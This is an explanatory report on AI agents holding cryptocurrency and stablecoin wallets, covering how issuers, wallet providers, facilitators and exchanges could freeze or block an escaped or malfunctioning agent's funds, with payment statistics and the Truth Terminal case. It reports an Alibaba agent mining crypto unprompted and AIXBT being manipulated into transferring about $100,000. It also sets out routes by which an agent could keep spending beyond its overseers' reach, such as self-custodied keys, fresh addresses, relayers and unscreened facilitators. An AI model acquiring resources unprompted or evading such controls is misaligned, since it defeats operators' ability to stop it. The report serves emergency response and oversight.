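# Cryptocurrency and stablecoin wallets held by AI agents, and the limits of issuer freezes

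## How money is held and moved on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger of balances and payments. Many computers keep identical copies of it, and no bank runs it. People use blockchains to hold and send cryptocurrencies, such as bitcoin and ether, and stablecoins, which are tokens that a company issues and tries to keep worth one dollar each. The largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by the American company Circle.

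Some holders are now AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps and use tools. These tools can include a wallet, the software or service that signs payments. Unlike ordinary finance, blockchains do not require a human or company behind every account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the freedom to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features most directly relevant to AI.

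The same freedom is a problem when an agent malfunctions, is stolen or escapes its operator's control. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that agents with crypto can do kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money cannot, partly because nobody can halt or reverse their payments. They also acknowledge that exchanges, wallet companies and stablecoin issuers keep some control. Anyone responding to an emergency would need to know who could take the agent's money away today, how fast, and how much would be left.

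### The key and the address

Suppose an agent owes a seller $10 and pays in USDC on Ethereum, the blockchain whose own currency is ether.

An agent controls its money with a private key, a secret number usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Software computes a public key from the private key, then computes a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the public key. The last 20 bytes of the hash are the address, written as "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal characters. The address can be public because nobody can work back from it to the private key.

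An address works like an account number, since the ledger records balances against it, but no institution issues it. Creating one is free and requires no name, so an agent can have many, and action against one address does not affect the others.

An agent's money is recorded on the blockchain, not stored in the agent's files. *Ethereum accounts*, part of the documentation at ethereum.org, explains that "you never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". Anyone who can use the key controls the address, and the ledger does not distinguish between the agent, its operator and someone who has copied the key.

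### Ten dollars, from signing to final record

The agent's software first writes a transaction, which is an instruction to the network. It addresses the transaction to the USDC smart contract rather than to the seller. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it, and this one keeps a list of addresses and their USDC balances. The transaction sends no ether to the contract. Its data field holds a short code meaning "transfer", the seller's address, and the amount. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so $10 appears as 10,000,000. The transaction also includes the most the agent will pay in fees and a serial number that prevents anyone from running it twice.

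Next, the agent's wallet signs the transaction by combining it with the private key. Only that key could have produced the resulting signature, and anyone can check it against the sender's address. Signing happens wherever the key is stored, so if the key is on the agent's own machine, no other party takes part.

The data field is raw hexadecimal, which makes this step hard to supervise. *Transactions*, also from ethereum.org, describes "blind signing", in which the signer cannot easily tell what the transaction will do. A wallet company that wants to refuse certain payments must first decode the data.

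The software then sends the signed transaction to a node, one of the computers that keep the ledger. According to Cyfrin Updraft's *The lifecycle of a transaction*, the node checks that the signature is valid and that the sender has enough ether for the fee, then passes the transaction to neighbouring nodes. The transaction waits in a shared pool. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one computer, called a validator, to build the next block of the ledger.

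Once a block includes the transaction, the nodes run the USDC contract. The transfer goes through only if the agent has enough USDC, neither address is on Circle's blacklist and Circle has not paused the contract. The contract makes the transfer by subtracting 10,000,000 from the agent's entry in its list of balances and adding it to the seller's.

The fee is paid in ether, but draining an agent's ether is a poor way to stop it from spending stablecoins. A plain ether transfer uses 21,000 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work, and a call to a contract uses more; the sample script in Circle's *Quickstart* allows at least 85,000 for sending USDC. An agent with a thousand dollars in USDC and no ether cannot submit its own transfer, but Circle built the USDC contract so that a holder can sign an authorization and pass it to a relayer, who submits it and pays the fee. In x402, an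 open standard that lets programs pay websites in stablecoins, a service called a facilitator submits the signed payment for the seller.

### Why nobody can call the payment back

A transfer is confirmed once it is in a block, but it can still be reversed for a short time. Validators sometimes replace the newest blocks, which is called a reorganization, and Circle warns that this can reverse transactions that looked settled. Each further block makes a reversal less likely. On Ethereum the block eventually becomes "finalized", after which, according to *Transactions*, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it. Before USDC moves from Ethereum to another blockchain, Circle waits for about 65 Ethereum blocks, which takes around 13 minutes according to its *Required Block Confirmations*.

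Other networks are much quicker at the start. Base, which the exchange Coinbase launched on top of Ethereum, has produced a complete block every 200 milliseconds since 5 November 2026, so documents that speak of two-second blocks are out of date. Base's *Transaction Finality* divides the rest into stages:

| Stage on Base | Time after sending | Chance of reversal, according to Base |
|---|---|---|
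| Transfer enters a Base block | about 200 milliseconds | near zero; fewer than 0.00000002% of transactions have ever been reorganized |
| Base posts a batch containing it to Ethereum | about 2 minutes | effectively zero; it has never happened |
| Ethereum finalizes that batch | about 20 minutes | in practice impossible |

Those twenty minutes don't help someone trying to stop the payment. They protect against accidents and attacks on the network, and no authority accepts requests to reorganize the chain. The payment has to be stopped before it is included in a block, which on Base happens a fifth of a second after the transaction arrives.

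Afterwards, the ordinary way to return the $10 is a new transfer signed with the seller's key. Circle, which runs the contract, does not offer to return the money itself. Its *USDC Terms* call the transactions "not reversible", and an earlier set of its risk disclosures adds that it "does not have the ability to reverse or recall any transaction once initiated". The payment company Stripe tells sellers in its *Stablecoin Payments* terms that nobody can cancel, modify or reverse a stablecoin transaction.

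Those statements describe the contract's current code. Circle can replace that code, and a new version could conceivably take money back, but emergency plans should not rely on this.

Stablecoin payments, like cash, have no chargebacks, but a payer can arrange in advance for a refund to be possible. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) is a smart contract that holds a payment for a fixed period, during which an arbiter can send the money only to the seller or to a refund address that the payer named at the outset. It cannot refund a payment that went directly to the seller. Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, has suggested "some degree of reversibility for fraud" where all parties agree. According to Unlock Blockchain's report on his *Financial Times* interview, this would be a layer of counter-payments on Arc, Circle's own blockchain, and the original transfer would stay in place.

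Anyone trying to take an agent's money can therefore reach only what the agent has not yet spent. If the agent has paid a seller $10 for computing time, the seller has the $10 and the agent has the computing time.

### Stablecoins have an administrator and native assets do not

The $10 was an entry in Circle's contract. Circle controls special addresses that can block an individual address, pause all transfers, replace the contract's code and appoint those who create and destroy tokens. When Circle freezes an address by putting it on the blacklist, the tokens stay where they are, but the holder's key can no longer move them.

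Unlike a token managed by a contract, ether is a native asset, meaning a blockchain's own currency, as is bitcoin. *Ethereum accounts* lists an ether balance among the four fields that make up every account. A payment of ether from one ordinary address to another lowers one balance and raises the other. It involves no token contract, and so no contract administrator. To block such payments, someone would have to gain control of most of the network's nodes, which Marino and Juels call hard to do.

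The same two researchers write that accounts on a blockchain "generally cannot be frozen", which is right about an agent's ether but too sweeping about its USDC. Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that issuers can freeze stablecoins, but reply that money launderers still use them, which suggests to them that the controls have limits. That is fair evidence about how many bad addresses issuers find or act on across a whole market, but it is weak evidence of how well a freeze works once somebody has identified the address, as a person cutting off a particular agent hopes to have done.

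Circle also has to block an address separately in each USDC contract. Circle's *USDC Contract Addresses* lists 34 blockchains, each with its own record of USDC balances. An address that Circle blocks on Ethereum can still spend USDC on Base until Circle blocks it there.

The administrator knows little about the holders. Under Circle's terms, people who hold USDC without a Circle account are not Circle's customers. They cannot exchange tokens for dollars with Circle until they open an account and pass identity checks, and Circle takes on no duty to trace where balances came from. The terms have every holder declare that they are at least 18 years old. An AI agent presumably does not meet this requirement, but the token contract still processes its transfers because the code cannot check a holder's age.

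### Who holds the key

In an emergency, the most important fact about a wallet is who holds its key. In a provider-held wallet, a company has all or part of the key, and the agent sends the company requests to sign, which it can decline. Circle, which issues USDC and also sells wallets to software developers, refuses transactions with addresses under US sanctions and then restricts the wallet from sending anything until it has reviewed the case. In self-custody, the holder alone has the key, so no company can refuse to sign. The key can be just a line in a text file, as in the sample script from Circle's *Quickstart*, which signs with it directly (Circle tells developers to use something more secure for real money). Seizing the machine may not prevent further transfers, since a copy of the key elsewhere works just as well. A provider can refuse to sign only with the keys it holds, so it cannot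 block transactions from a second address whose key the same agent keeps in a text file.

### Who can refuse a payment

Five kinds of party may block an agent's payment: the wallet provider, the facilitator, the issuer, the seller and the exchange, which is a company that swaps crypto for ordinary money or other crypto. Exchanges matter because identity enters the system there. Allen and colleagues recount that 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, treats exchangers of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. All five parties can look up addresses and amounts on a public ledger such as Ethereum's, so the last column of the table covers what the ledger leaves out or what happens out of each party's reach.

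| Party | What it can refuse | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | To sign with a key that it holds | Other keys the agent may have, and payments the agent signs with them |
| Facilitator | To check a signed payment and submit it for the seller | Who controls the paying address; payments the agent sends through another service or submits itself |
| Issuer | To let its own token move to or from an address; to redeem tokens for dollars | Who or what holds the key, unless the holder has an account with it; what the payment buys |
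| Exchange | To open an account, accept a deposit, make a swap or pay out | Whether an identified customer is acting for an agent; the purpose of payments that never pass through it |
| Seller | To deliver the goods or service | Whether the payer is an agent, and on whose behalf it is buying |

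## How AI agents pay and get paid in stablecoins

When a web server cannot send what a browser asked for, it replies with a numbered code, such as 404 for a missing page. In 1997 the engineers building the web reserved code 402 for "Payment Required", expecting that people would one day routinely pay for pages. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a report with the data firm Artemis, this never happened because fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic.

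The x402 standard uses the HTTP 402 status code to request payment. A seller's server sends the price in a 402 reply, and the buyer's program pays in stablecoins and repeats the request. The buyer needs a funded wallet, but no account, card or password, so an agent can pay a seller it has never dealt with.

### A three-cent purchase

Suppose an agent holds USDC on Base and wants a page of market data that costs three cents. Its software sends an ordinary web request for the page, and the seller's server replies with code 402 and a list of the payments it accepts. Under the *x402 Specification v2*, each entry on the list gives the network, the token, the amount, the seller's address and a time limit. Three cents of USDC appears as 30,000. The seller decides which tokens to list, so an agent that holds none of them cannot buy the page, even if it has other money.

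The agent's software picks an entry and signs an authorization for a single transfer of 30,000 units from the agent's address to the seller's within a stated period. The authorization includes a random number that stops anyone from using it twice. A company that holds the agent's key can refuse to sign, but Privy's *x402 sanctions screening*, a guide from a wallet company, warns that a rule covering only ordinary transactions misses x402 payments. Anyone asking a wallet company to cut off an agent should therefore ask it to refuse to sign authorizations as well as ordinary transactions.

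A payment the agent signed just before the cut-off can still go through. In the specification's example, the authorization stays valid for 65 seconds, so the seller could still collect for about a minute after the cut-off.

The software now requests the page again with the signed authorization attached. The server can check the authorization itself or pass it to a facilitator. The specification gives the facilitator six things to check:

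- the signature is genuine
- the paying address has enough tokens
- the amount covers the price
- the authorization is within its valid period
- its details match what the seller asked for
- a simulated transfer succeeds

The simulation should catch an address that Circle has frozen. None of the six checks concerns sanctions or the identity of the payer.

According to x402's *Facilitator*, the server prepares the data as soon as the check succeeds, but sends it only after the payment has gone through. The server passes the authorization to the facilitator a second time, and the facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the fee. If the facilitator refuses to submit it, or Circle's contract rejects the transfer, the agent gets another 402 reply and no data, and the seller has prepared the data without being paid. The facilitator cannot change the amount or send the money elsewhere,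 because any change would invalidate the signature. It also never holds the money, so no one can seize the money from it.

Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, the server sends the data. A seller could still withhold the data and keep the agent's three cents. Coinbase, which runs the largest facilitator on Base, aims to check 95% of payments there within 60 milliseconds and settle 95% within 900 milliseconds. No person can intervene in a payment at that speed, so a block works only if it is already in place.

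Agents can earn money in the same way. An agent that runs a web server puts its own address on the list, and buyers' payments go straight there. Coinbase's searchable catalogue of sellers, the Bazaar, has no registration form. A listing appears after the seller's first successful payment through Coinbase's facilitator, and Coinbase says the catalogue has no delisting mechanism. In an emergency, income can replace money the agent has lost. But selling also makes the agent easier to trace, because anyone who requests the page can read the address that receives the money.

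### Which payments anyone screens

Coinbase screens every payment its facilitator handles, once when checking it and again when settling it. It compares the payer's and recipient's addresses with the sanctions lists of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and looks for signs of risk in the transaction. If Coinbase declines the payment, the buyer keeps the money and the seller does not deliver.

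The x402 standard does not require screening. Anyone can run a facilitator, and a seller can do without one. Companies may have legal reasons to screen anyway. In a July 2026 article, the law firm Cahill asked who would be liable under US sanctions if an agent paid a sanctioned wallet with no human involved.

Coinbase's screening covers much of the x402 traffic on the Base blockchain but very little on the Solana blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined x402 payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 and identified 30 facilitators. Coinbase's handled 63.5% of the payments. Part of the reason may be that developers start with Coinbase's facilitator. Cloudflare, which provides services to many websites, uses Coinbase's public facilitator in all its x402 examples. On Solana, Coinbase handled less than 2% of payments, while another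 facilitator, Dexter, handled 68%.

So if Coinbase refused an agent's address, the agent would lose the route that most x402 payments on Base take, but its payments on Solana would barely be affected. The seller chooses the facilitator, so the agent would have to find a seller that uses a different one.

Screening also works only if someone has already flagged the address. Privy points out that a list of blocked addresses does not catch newly generated ones. A malfunctioning agent's address will probably not be on any sanctions list, and a facilitator would have no reason to block it until someone reported it.

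### Who governs the standard

Coinbase released the x402 standard on 6 May 2025. API Evangelist, a site that follows software standards, credits Erik Reppel, Nemil Dalal and Dan Kim with writing it. On 2 April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that Coinbase was contributing x402 to a new x402 Foundation. The foundation began operating on 14 July with 40 members. Salivio (2026), in *Linux Foundation launches x402 Foundation with 40 members*, lists Circle among the leading members, along with Adyen, AWS, American Express and Cloudflare.

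According to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*, the new body manages business governance and funding, and anyone may take part in the technical work. Neither role involves handling payments, so the x402 Foundation is the wrong organization to contact when a payment must be stopped urgently. Coinbase can refuse payments because it runs a facilitator, and Circle can because it runs the USDC token.

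Stripe and the company Tempo launched a rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, in mid-March 2026. Visa, which contributed to it, reports that the protocol settled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks.

### How much agents pay

Published totals for agent payments differ almost fivefold over nearly the same period. OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that the trading firm Keyrock counted more than $73 million over 176 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, 98.6% of it in USDC. Visa and Artemis found $15.0 million over 109.6 million x402 transactions between x402's launch in May 2025 and 21 April 2026.

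Much of the gap probably comes from what each source counted. Visa's total leaves out payments that Artemis identified as tests or as "wash" activity, in which somebody moves money between their own addresses to make a service look busy. Ling and colleagues identified x402 payments more strictly, counting USDC transfers on Base only if one of the 30 known facilitators had submitted them. However, they kept wash payments in their headline total. They also made a rougher count for Solana. Coinbase publishes a total for its own facilitator.

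| Count | Period | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, as OpenZeppelin reports it | May 2025 to April 2026 | Payments by AI agents on blockchains | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | x402, without identified wash and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | x402 payments in USDC through known facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
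| Ling and colleagues, Solana | Same period | USDC payments through known facilitators | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | 18 cents |
| Coinbase | Up to August 2026 | Its own facilitator on Base and Solana | More than 100 million | $28 million | At most 28 cents |

I calculated the averages in the table by dividing each value by its number of payments, and two of them contradict the published descriptions. MetaTrader's *Crypto Payments Go Autonomous As AI Agents Execute 176M Transactions* gives Keyrock's average as about 31 cents, which implies a total of about $55 million. Visa writes that the average payment is "a fraction of a cent", but its own figures give an average of 14 cents.

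These averages overstate the typical purchase because a small number of larger payments pulls them up. Ling and colleagues found that 35% of payments on Solana were for exactly five cents. According to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, a query at Firecrawl, which sells web scraping, costs one cent. He also mentions sellers of browser sessions, image generation and contact details for sales teams.

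Ling and colleagues' figures for Coinbase's facilitator on the two blockchains add up to $28.2 million, very close to the $28 million that Coinbase claims. The company is not inflating how much money passes through its service, but these totals don't show how much of that money pays for anything.

Levine's article disputes a Bloomberg report, which cited x402.org, that agents made $24 million in payments over 30 days. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives the period as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Levine looked up the same period with the data provider Allium and found about $3 million. An analyst at Artemis then removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm that would benefit from a higher figure, so his preference for the lowest one deserves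 some weight.

### Payments that operators make to themselves

The facilitator pays the blockchain fee, so someone with two addresses can pay themselves through x402 as often as they like and lose almost nothing. They have a reason to do it, because public indexes rank services by number of payments. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in blockchain fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

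To separate trade from circulation, the researchers traced where each buyer's money had come from and where each seller's money went next. If the same source had funded a group of buyers that all paid one seller, they treated the group as a single cluster. Then they sorted the payments on Base by what the ledger could prove:

| Kind of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
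| Fictitious: an address pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed cluster | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: buyer and seller belong to the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside any known cluster | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest example of internal payment involves the service lnpay. Someone put $10,000 into 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address, and 98% of the $415,765 it received went back to the original funder. The whole exercise cost about $6,900.

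Such payments are sensitive to price. On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began charging for its facilitator, and the fee is now a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand each month. Daily payments on Base then fell by about 684,000. Some large operators were also winding down within days of that date, and Ling and colleagues do not claim to separate the effect of the fee from the effect of those wind-downs. The number of distinct payers had already been falling for months, from about 175,000 in October to 47,000 in December, while payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. Growing demand from new agents would more likely have increased the number of payers.

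This evidence is weakest on the internal payments, because a company that holds wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account, and its customers may be buying real services. Ling and colleagues accept this and do not call the internal payments fraudulent. They conclude that genuine trade on Base was between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that demonstrably reached a seller in Coinbase's catalogue, and the upper figure is everything they could not prove fictitious.

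That range is wide, but its middle fits the other estimates. The unattributed payments come to $12.8 million over 280 days, or about $1.4 million a month. Visa's total works out to about $1.3 million a month and Levine's to $1.6 million. Visa's and Levine's figures both rely on Artemis's filtering, so they are not independent of each other, but Ling and colleagues used a different method. Genuine spending through x402 was probably closer to one or two million dollars a month than to $24 million, at least until the summer of 2026.

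The most recent figures show no sign of a sudden change in the total value of payments. The newsletter Own Your Mind reported that the number of payments rose fivefold around the start of July while the dollar total fell, and cautioned that one large user could have caused the jump. Coinbase's running total in August was $28 million, the same as the total Ling and colleagues calculated for June, though rounding could hide a difference of several hundred thousand dollars. Saying more would require independent counts for the autumn.

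An agent would have struggled to cover its expenses from x402 sales. Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base in June 2026, but they directed payments to only 811 addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had each earned less than $4 in total. An agent could do better than the typical seller, and the low figures partly reflect abandoned experiments. Still, an estimate of how long an agent can keep going should be based on the actual deposits to its address, not on an assumption that x402 brings in much.

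### Where $600 million could come from

Some promotional articles give totals far above any of these. BlockEden.xyz's *The AI Agent Economy Needs Crypto Rails* claims, without a source beside the figure, that x402 processed more than $600 million in 2025 and 2026. Even Bloomberg's $24 million a month would total only $288 million over a year.

One possible explanation is how the USDC contract records these payments. The 402 exchange between buyer and seller takes place off the blockchain. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, the resulting transfer looks like any other that a holder has authorized with a signature, including transfers unrelated to x402. Counting all such transfers gives an upper limit on x402 payments.

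That limit is very loose. Ling and colleagues found that authorized USDC transfers on Base totaled $772 million during the period they studied, but those submitted by known facilitators totaled only $44.1 million. The difference comes mostly from a relatively small number of large transfers. The 57,356 transfers above $1,000 make up 89% of the $772 million and average about $12,000 each, an implausible price for a web page or a database query. Counting all authorized transfers produces totals of about the same size as the $600 million claim, although BlockEden.xyz may have arrived at its figure in some other way.

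An even cruder method would add up every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted an authorized payment. That gives $42.3 billion, because those addresses also move large sums for other purposes.

### The seller's list as a point of control

Almost all the payments in these counts are in USDC. Keyrock puts the share at 98.6%, and *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) also describes x402 as settling almost entirely in USDC. According to MetaTrader's account of its report, Keyrock considered this a danger to the market because regulatory action against Circle, a long outage or a fall in the token's price would leave agents with no other way to settle. The concentration also makes it easier to stop an agent, because Circle can block nearly every payment of this kind from an address once it knows the address.

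If most x402 payments are operators paying themselves, however, the 98.6% figure mainly reflects which token those operators used, and an honest seller might accept others. Ling and colleagues counted only USDC, so their data cannot settle this.

Real sellers also have technical reasons to favour USDC. The usual x402 payment on Base works only with tokens whose contracts accept signed authorizations, such as USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin. Coinbase's facilitator accepts many other tokens through a mechanism called Permit2, but the buyer must give a one-time approval and may have to pay a blockchain fee to do so. A seller who wants as many buyers as possible has little reason to ask for a less convenient token.

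An agent whose remaining money is in ether must swap it for USDC before it can pay a seller that accepts only USDC. It has to find someone to make the swap, and the USDC arrives at an address that Circle can freeze. The seller creates this obstacle by choosing what to accept, without knowing anything about the agent.

A seller can remove the obstacle just as easily by adding another token to its list of accepted tokens. The x402 specification allows any suitable token on Ethereum-type networks and any standard token on Solana. The list does not affect payments outside x402. An agent can send a plain transfer to someone who accepts it, and Visa expects agents acting for a person, such as those booking a flight, to use mostly cards.

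Anyone can find out which tokens a seller accepts, because the seller lists them before taking payment. Ling and colleagues sent one request without payment to each of the 910 websites in Coinbase's catalogue that advertised payment on Base, and 474 replied with a valid request for payment. Someone who knows which sellers an agent depends on, such as its supplier of computing power, can send the same request to find out whether the agent needs USDC to keep running.

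## AI agents that have held crypto, from Truth Terminal on

Few agents have earned much through x402, and the AI program with the best-known crypto fortune, Truth Terminal, got its money from gifts. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Gifts of cryptocurrency raised its holdings to tens of millions of dollars on paper, and news reports called it the first AI millionaire. The reports cover these sums much better than they cover who could sign for its wallet, which anyone who had to cut such a program off from its money would need to know.

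### A chatbot asks for money

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, built Truth Terminal in 2024. He started from Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further on transcripts of his conversations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, he puts the extra text at about 500 megabytes. The account first posted on 17 June 2024. Many of its posts were about a joke religion centred on Goatse, an obscene picture from the early web.

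Ayrey let the model use a computer but not publish freely. Walker's 2025 BBC article, *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*, describes a program called World Interface that lets the model open applications, browse the web and read its feed on X. The model generates possible posts, and nothing goes out until Ayrey picks one. He told Walker that he tries to choose the one that best represents the model's intent, and that he prompts for alternatives when it is about to post something terrible. He told CIP much the same. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* is therefore wrong that the bot produces its posts "without human involvement".

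In July 2024 the account began talking on X with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In its posts, the bot asked for money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July to an address the account had posted. He has called it a grant with no strings attached.

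Accounts differ on what Andreessen thought he was funding. Ayrey told Walker that Andreessen privately checked whether the bot was truly autonomous before giving the money. According to Protos, Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and both men played up the story. Andreessen did not answer the BBC's request for comment.

MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports, unlike Walker and Protos, that the bot first gave Andreessen a bitcoin address it had made up, and that Ayrey hurried to create a real wallet. MDZ claims that the money would otherwise have been lost forever. This is doubtful, because a bitcoin address contains a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest, and wallet software normally rejects an address whose checksum is wrong. Still, the story illustrates that a language model can appear to have a wallet by writing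 something that looks like an address, even if no key exists for it.

### An anonymous stranger makes GOAT

On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. It was a memecoin, a token based on a joke, and the price of such a token depends on how much attention the joke gets. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* reports that an anonymous developer appears to have launched GOAT on Pump.fun, a service for creating memecoins on the Solana blockchain.

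A different story spread online, in which the AI had taken Andreessen's bitcoin and launched its own token. Ayrey denied it, saying that neither he nor Truth Terminal created GOAT. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), from Andreessen's own firm, supports his denial and credits an anonymous developer, although it also presents the bot as autonomous.

The model's output still mattered. The Defiant reports that the bot had earlier pitched Andreessen a token launch open only to people who had engaged with it enough on X, and The Block reports that one of its posts had mentioned the idea behind GOAT. Once the token existed, Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned it. Practically every answer was an endorsement, so Ayrey decided to publish the post. The consistent answers did not show that the model understood how an endorsement would affect the price.

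Traders then sent the bot a large amount of GOAT in the hope that it would promote the coin, as they often do with the subject of a memecoin. A week after the endorsement, according to Blockworks, GOAT had a market value of just under $300 million and the bot's public wallet held more than $500,000. GOAT's market value passed $1 billion within a month, and by October 2025 it had settled around $80 million.

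Estimates of the bot's own holdings at their peak range from $43 million to more than $66 million. CryptoRank gives the lowest figure, for a portfolio of more than 500 donated tokens in early 2025. Walker gives about $50 million in one passage and more than $66 million in another. Each estimate is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which can double or halve in weeks, so the spread is unsurprising.

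Nobody could have spent the full amount of any of these figures. CryptoRank points out that selling the donated tokens would more or less kill the projects behind them, because memecoins have too few buyers to absorb a large sale. An estimate of how long an agent can fund itself will therefore be far too high if it is based on a headline valuation.

Separating the model's contribution from everyone else's leaves a short list:

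| Event | What the model produced | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, July 2024 | Posts asking for money | Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin |
| Launch of GOAT, October 2024 | Posts about Goatse that supplied the theme | An anonymous developer created the token |
| Endorsement, October 2024 | Answers in favour of GOAT | Ayrey asked the question and approved the post |
| Growth of the holdings, to early 2025 | Further posts praising GOAT | Traders raised the price and sent gifts |
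| Sale of another memecoin, Fartcoin, January 2025 | Nothing reported | Ayrey and a finance committee accepted a private offer |

### Who could sign for Truth Terminal

In an October 2024 statement on X, which appears in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey wrote that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, such as a trust, designed to meet the bot's needs. He promised not to change its token holdings until a transparent way of governing them was in place.

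All Global News' *Truth Terminal* describes a stricter arrangement for the money from Andreessen. Ayrey has no direct access to it, and withdrawals need approval from both him and a group called the Truth Terminal council. Both accounts could be true if the arrangement changed. CoinGape reports that Ayrey announced the last migration of the bot's treasury on 27 November 2024. The second approver might have been added then, but that is a guess.

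In both accounts, people approve the transactions. MDZ's comes closest to describing the model as in control. It reports that Ayrey connected the new wallet to the AI's system and that the first payment was $1,000 for access to an image generator, but that payment went to Ayrey. The same article opens by claiming that the AI cannot spend any of its fortune.

It is less clear whether Ayrey then handed the wallet over. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to hold the bot's intellectual property and wallets. According to CryptoRank, a review had found him legally responsible for both, and the foundation could hire staff and buy the processors that AI models run on. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* reports that he had found a low-risk way to assign custody of the tokens to the foundation, and that he called the structure a short-term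 measure, similar to a guardianship.

Nine months later, the handover still seems to have been incomplete. In October 2025, Walker identified the foundation as the Truth Collective and reported that it "will be" a non-profit that owns the wallets. None of these accounts reports that the foundation has taken over the keys, and Walker's is the latest with a date. A responder in 2026 would have to ask Ayrey whether it has, because the blockchain does not show who has a key or record a change of legal owner.

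The Fartcoin sale shows how decisions about the bot's assets were made by then. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that Ayrey and the bot's finance committee discussed in early January how to manage the assets without upsetting the market, and accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer. The sale took place on 21 January, and the proceeds were used to buy more GOAT. CoinGape's headline describes Truth Terminal as "dumping" the tokens. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* more accurately describes the founder as selling them.

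Truth Terminal's wallet was therefore effectively a provider-held wallet, with Ayrey as the provider. Someone with authority over him could have blocked transfers without any action on the blockchain. An agent that holds its own keys, however, can sign transactions without anyone's approval, so the Fartcoin sale does not support CryptoRank's conclusion that all AI agents have human-controlled wallets.

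### A mistaken transfer, a theft and unrequested mining

Marino and Juels open their paper with three incidents in which software acted more on its own than in the Truth Terminal case. All three were much smaller than the events in the Truth Terminal headlines.

Lobstar Wilde was an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run AI agents with access to tools. It tried to tip somebody $100 worth of SOL, Solana's own currency, but sent tokens worth $450,000 instead. Marino and Juels add that the transfer raised the price of SOL by 32%. This is almost certainly wrong, because SOL trades in such volume that $450,000 would barely affect its price. A 32% rise is more plausible for a small token, perhaps the one the agent sent by mistake.

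AIXBT was a popular agent that owned ether. An attacker got it to send about $100,000 worth to an address the attacker chose. The agent's wallet produced valid signatures, so Ethereum processed the transfers as ordinary payments.

In the third incident, researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started to mine cryptocurrency, using computing power to earn newly issued coins, without being told to. Marino and Juels do not report how much it earned, or whether the coins reached an address that the agent controlled. The incident is better evidence that an agent may try to obtain money unprompted than that one can keep it.

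A human check before signing would probably have stopped the first two losses. A spending limit is meant to catch errors like a $100 tip that becomes a $450,000 payment. It would not have stopped the Alibaba agent from mining, because mined coins come from the network itself and need no permission from a wallet company. The researchers could stop that agent only because it was running on computers they had access to.

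The assets in these cases also differ from those in x402, where nearly all payments are in USDC. Truth Terminal held bitcoin and memecoins, AIXBT lost ether, and mining pays in a blockchain's own currency. None of the reported holdings were dollar stablecoins, so neither Circle nor Tether could have frozen them. Agents that receive gifts, trade or mine may hold most of their wealth in assets like these.

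### Marino and Juels's argument that agents with crypto are a new danger

Marino and Juels see these incidents as early signs of harms that agents with ordinary money could not cause. Their argument can be set out in four premises.

1. No institution runs a blockchain, so in general nobody can halt a transfer, reverse it or remove a smart contract.
2. Addresses carry no names, so it is hard to trace harmful activity to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent and not a person is behind it.
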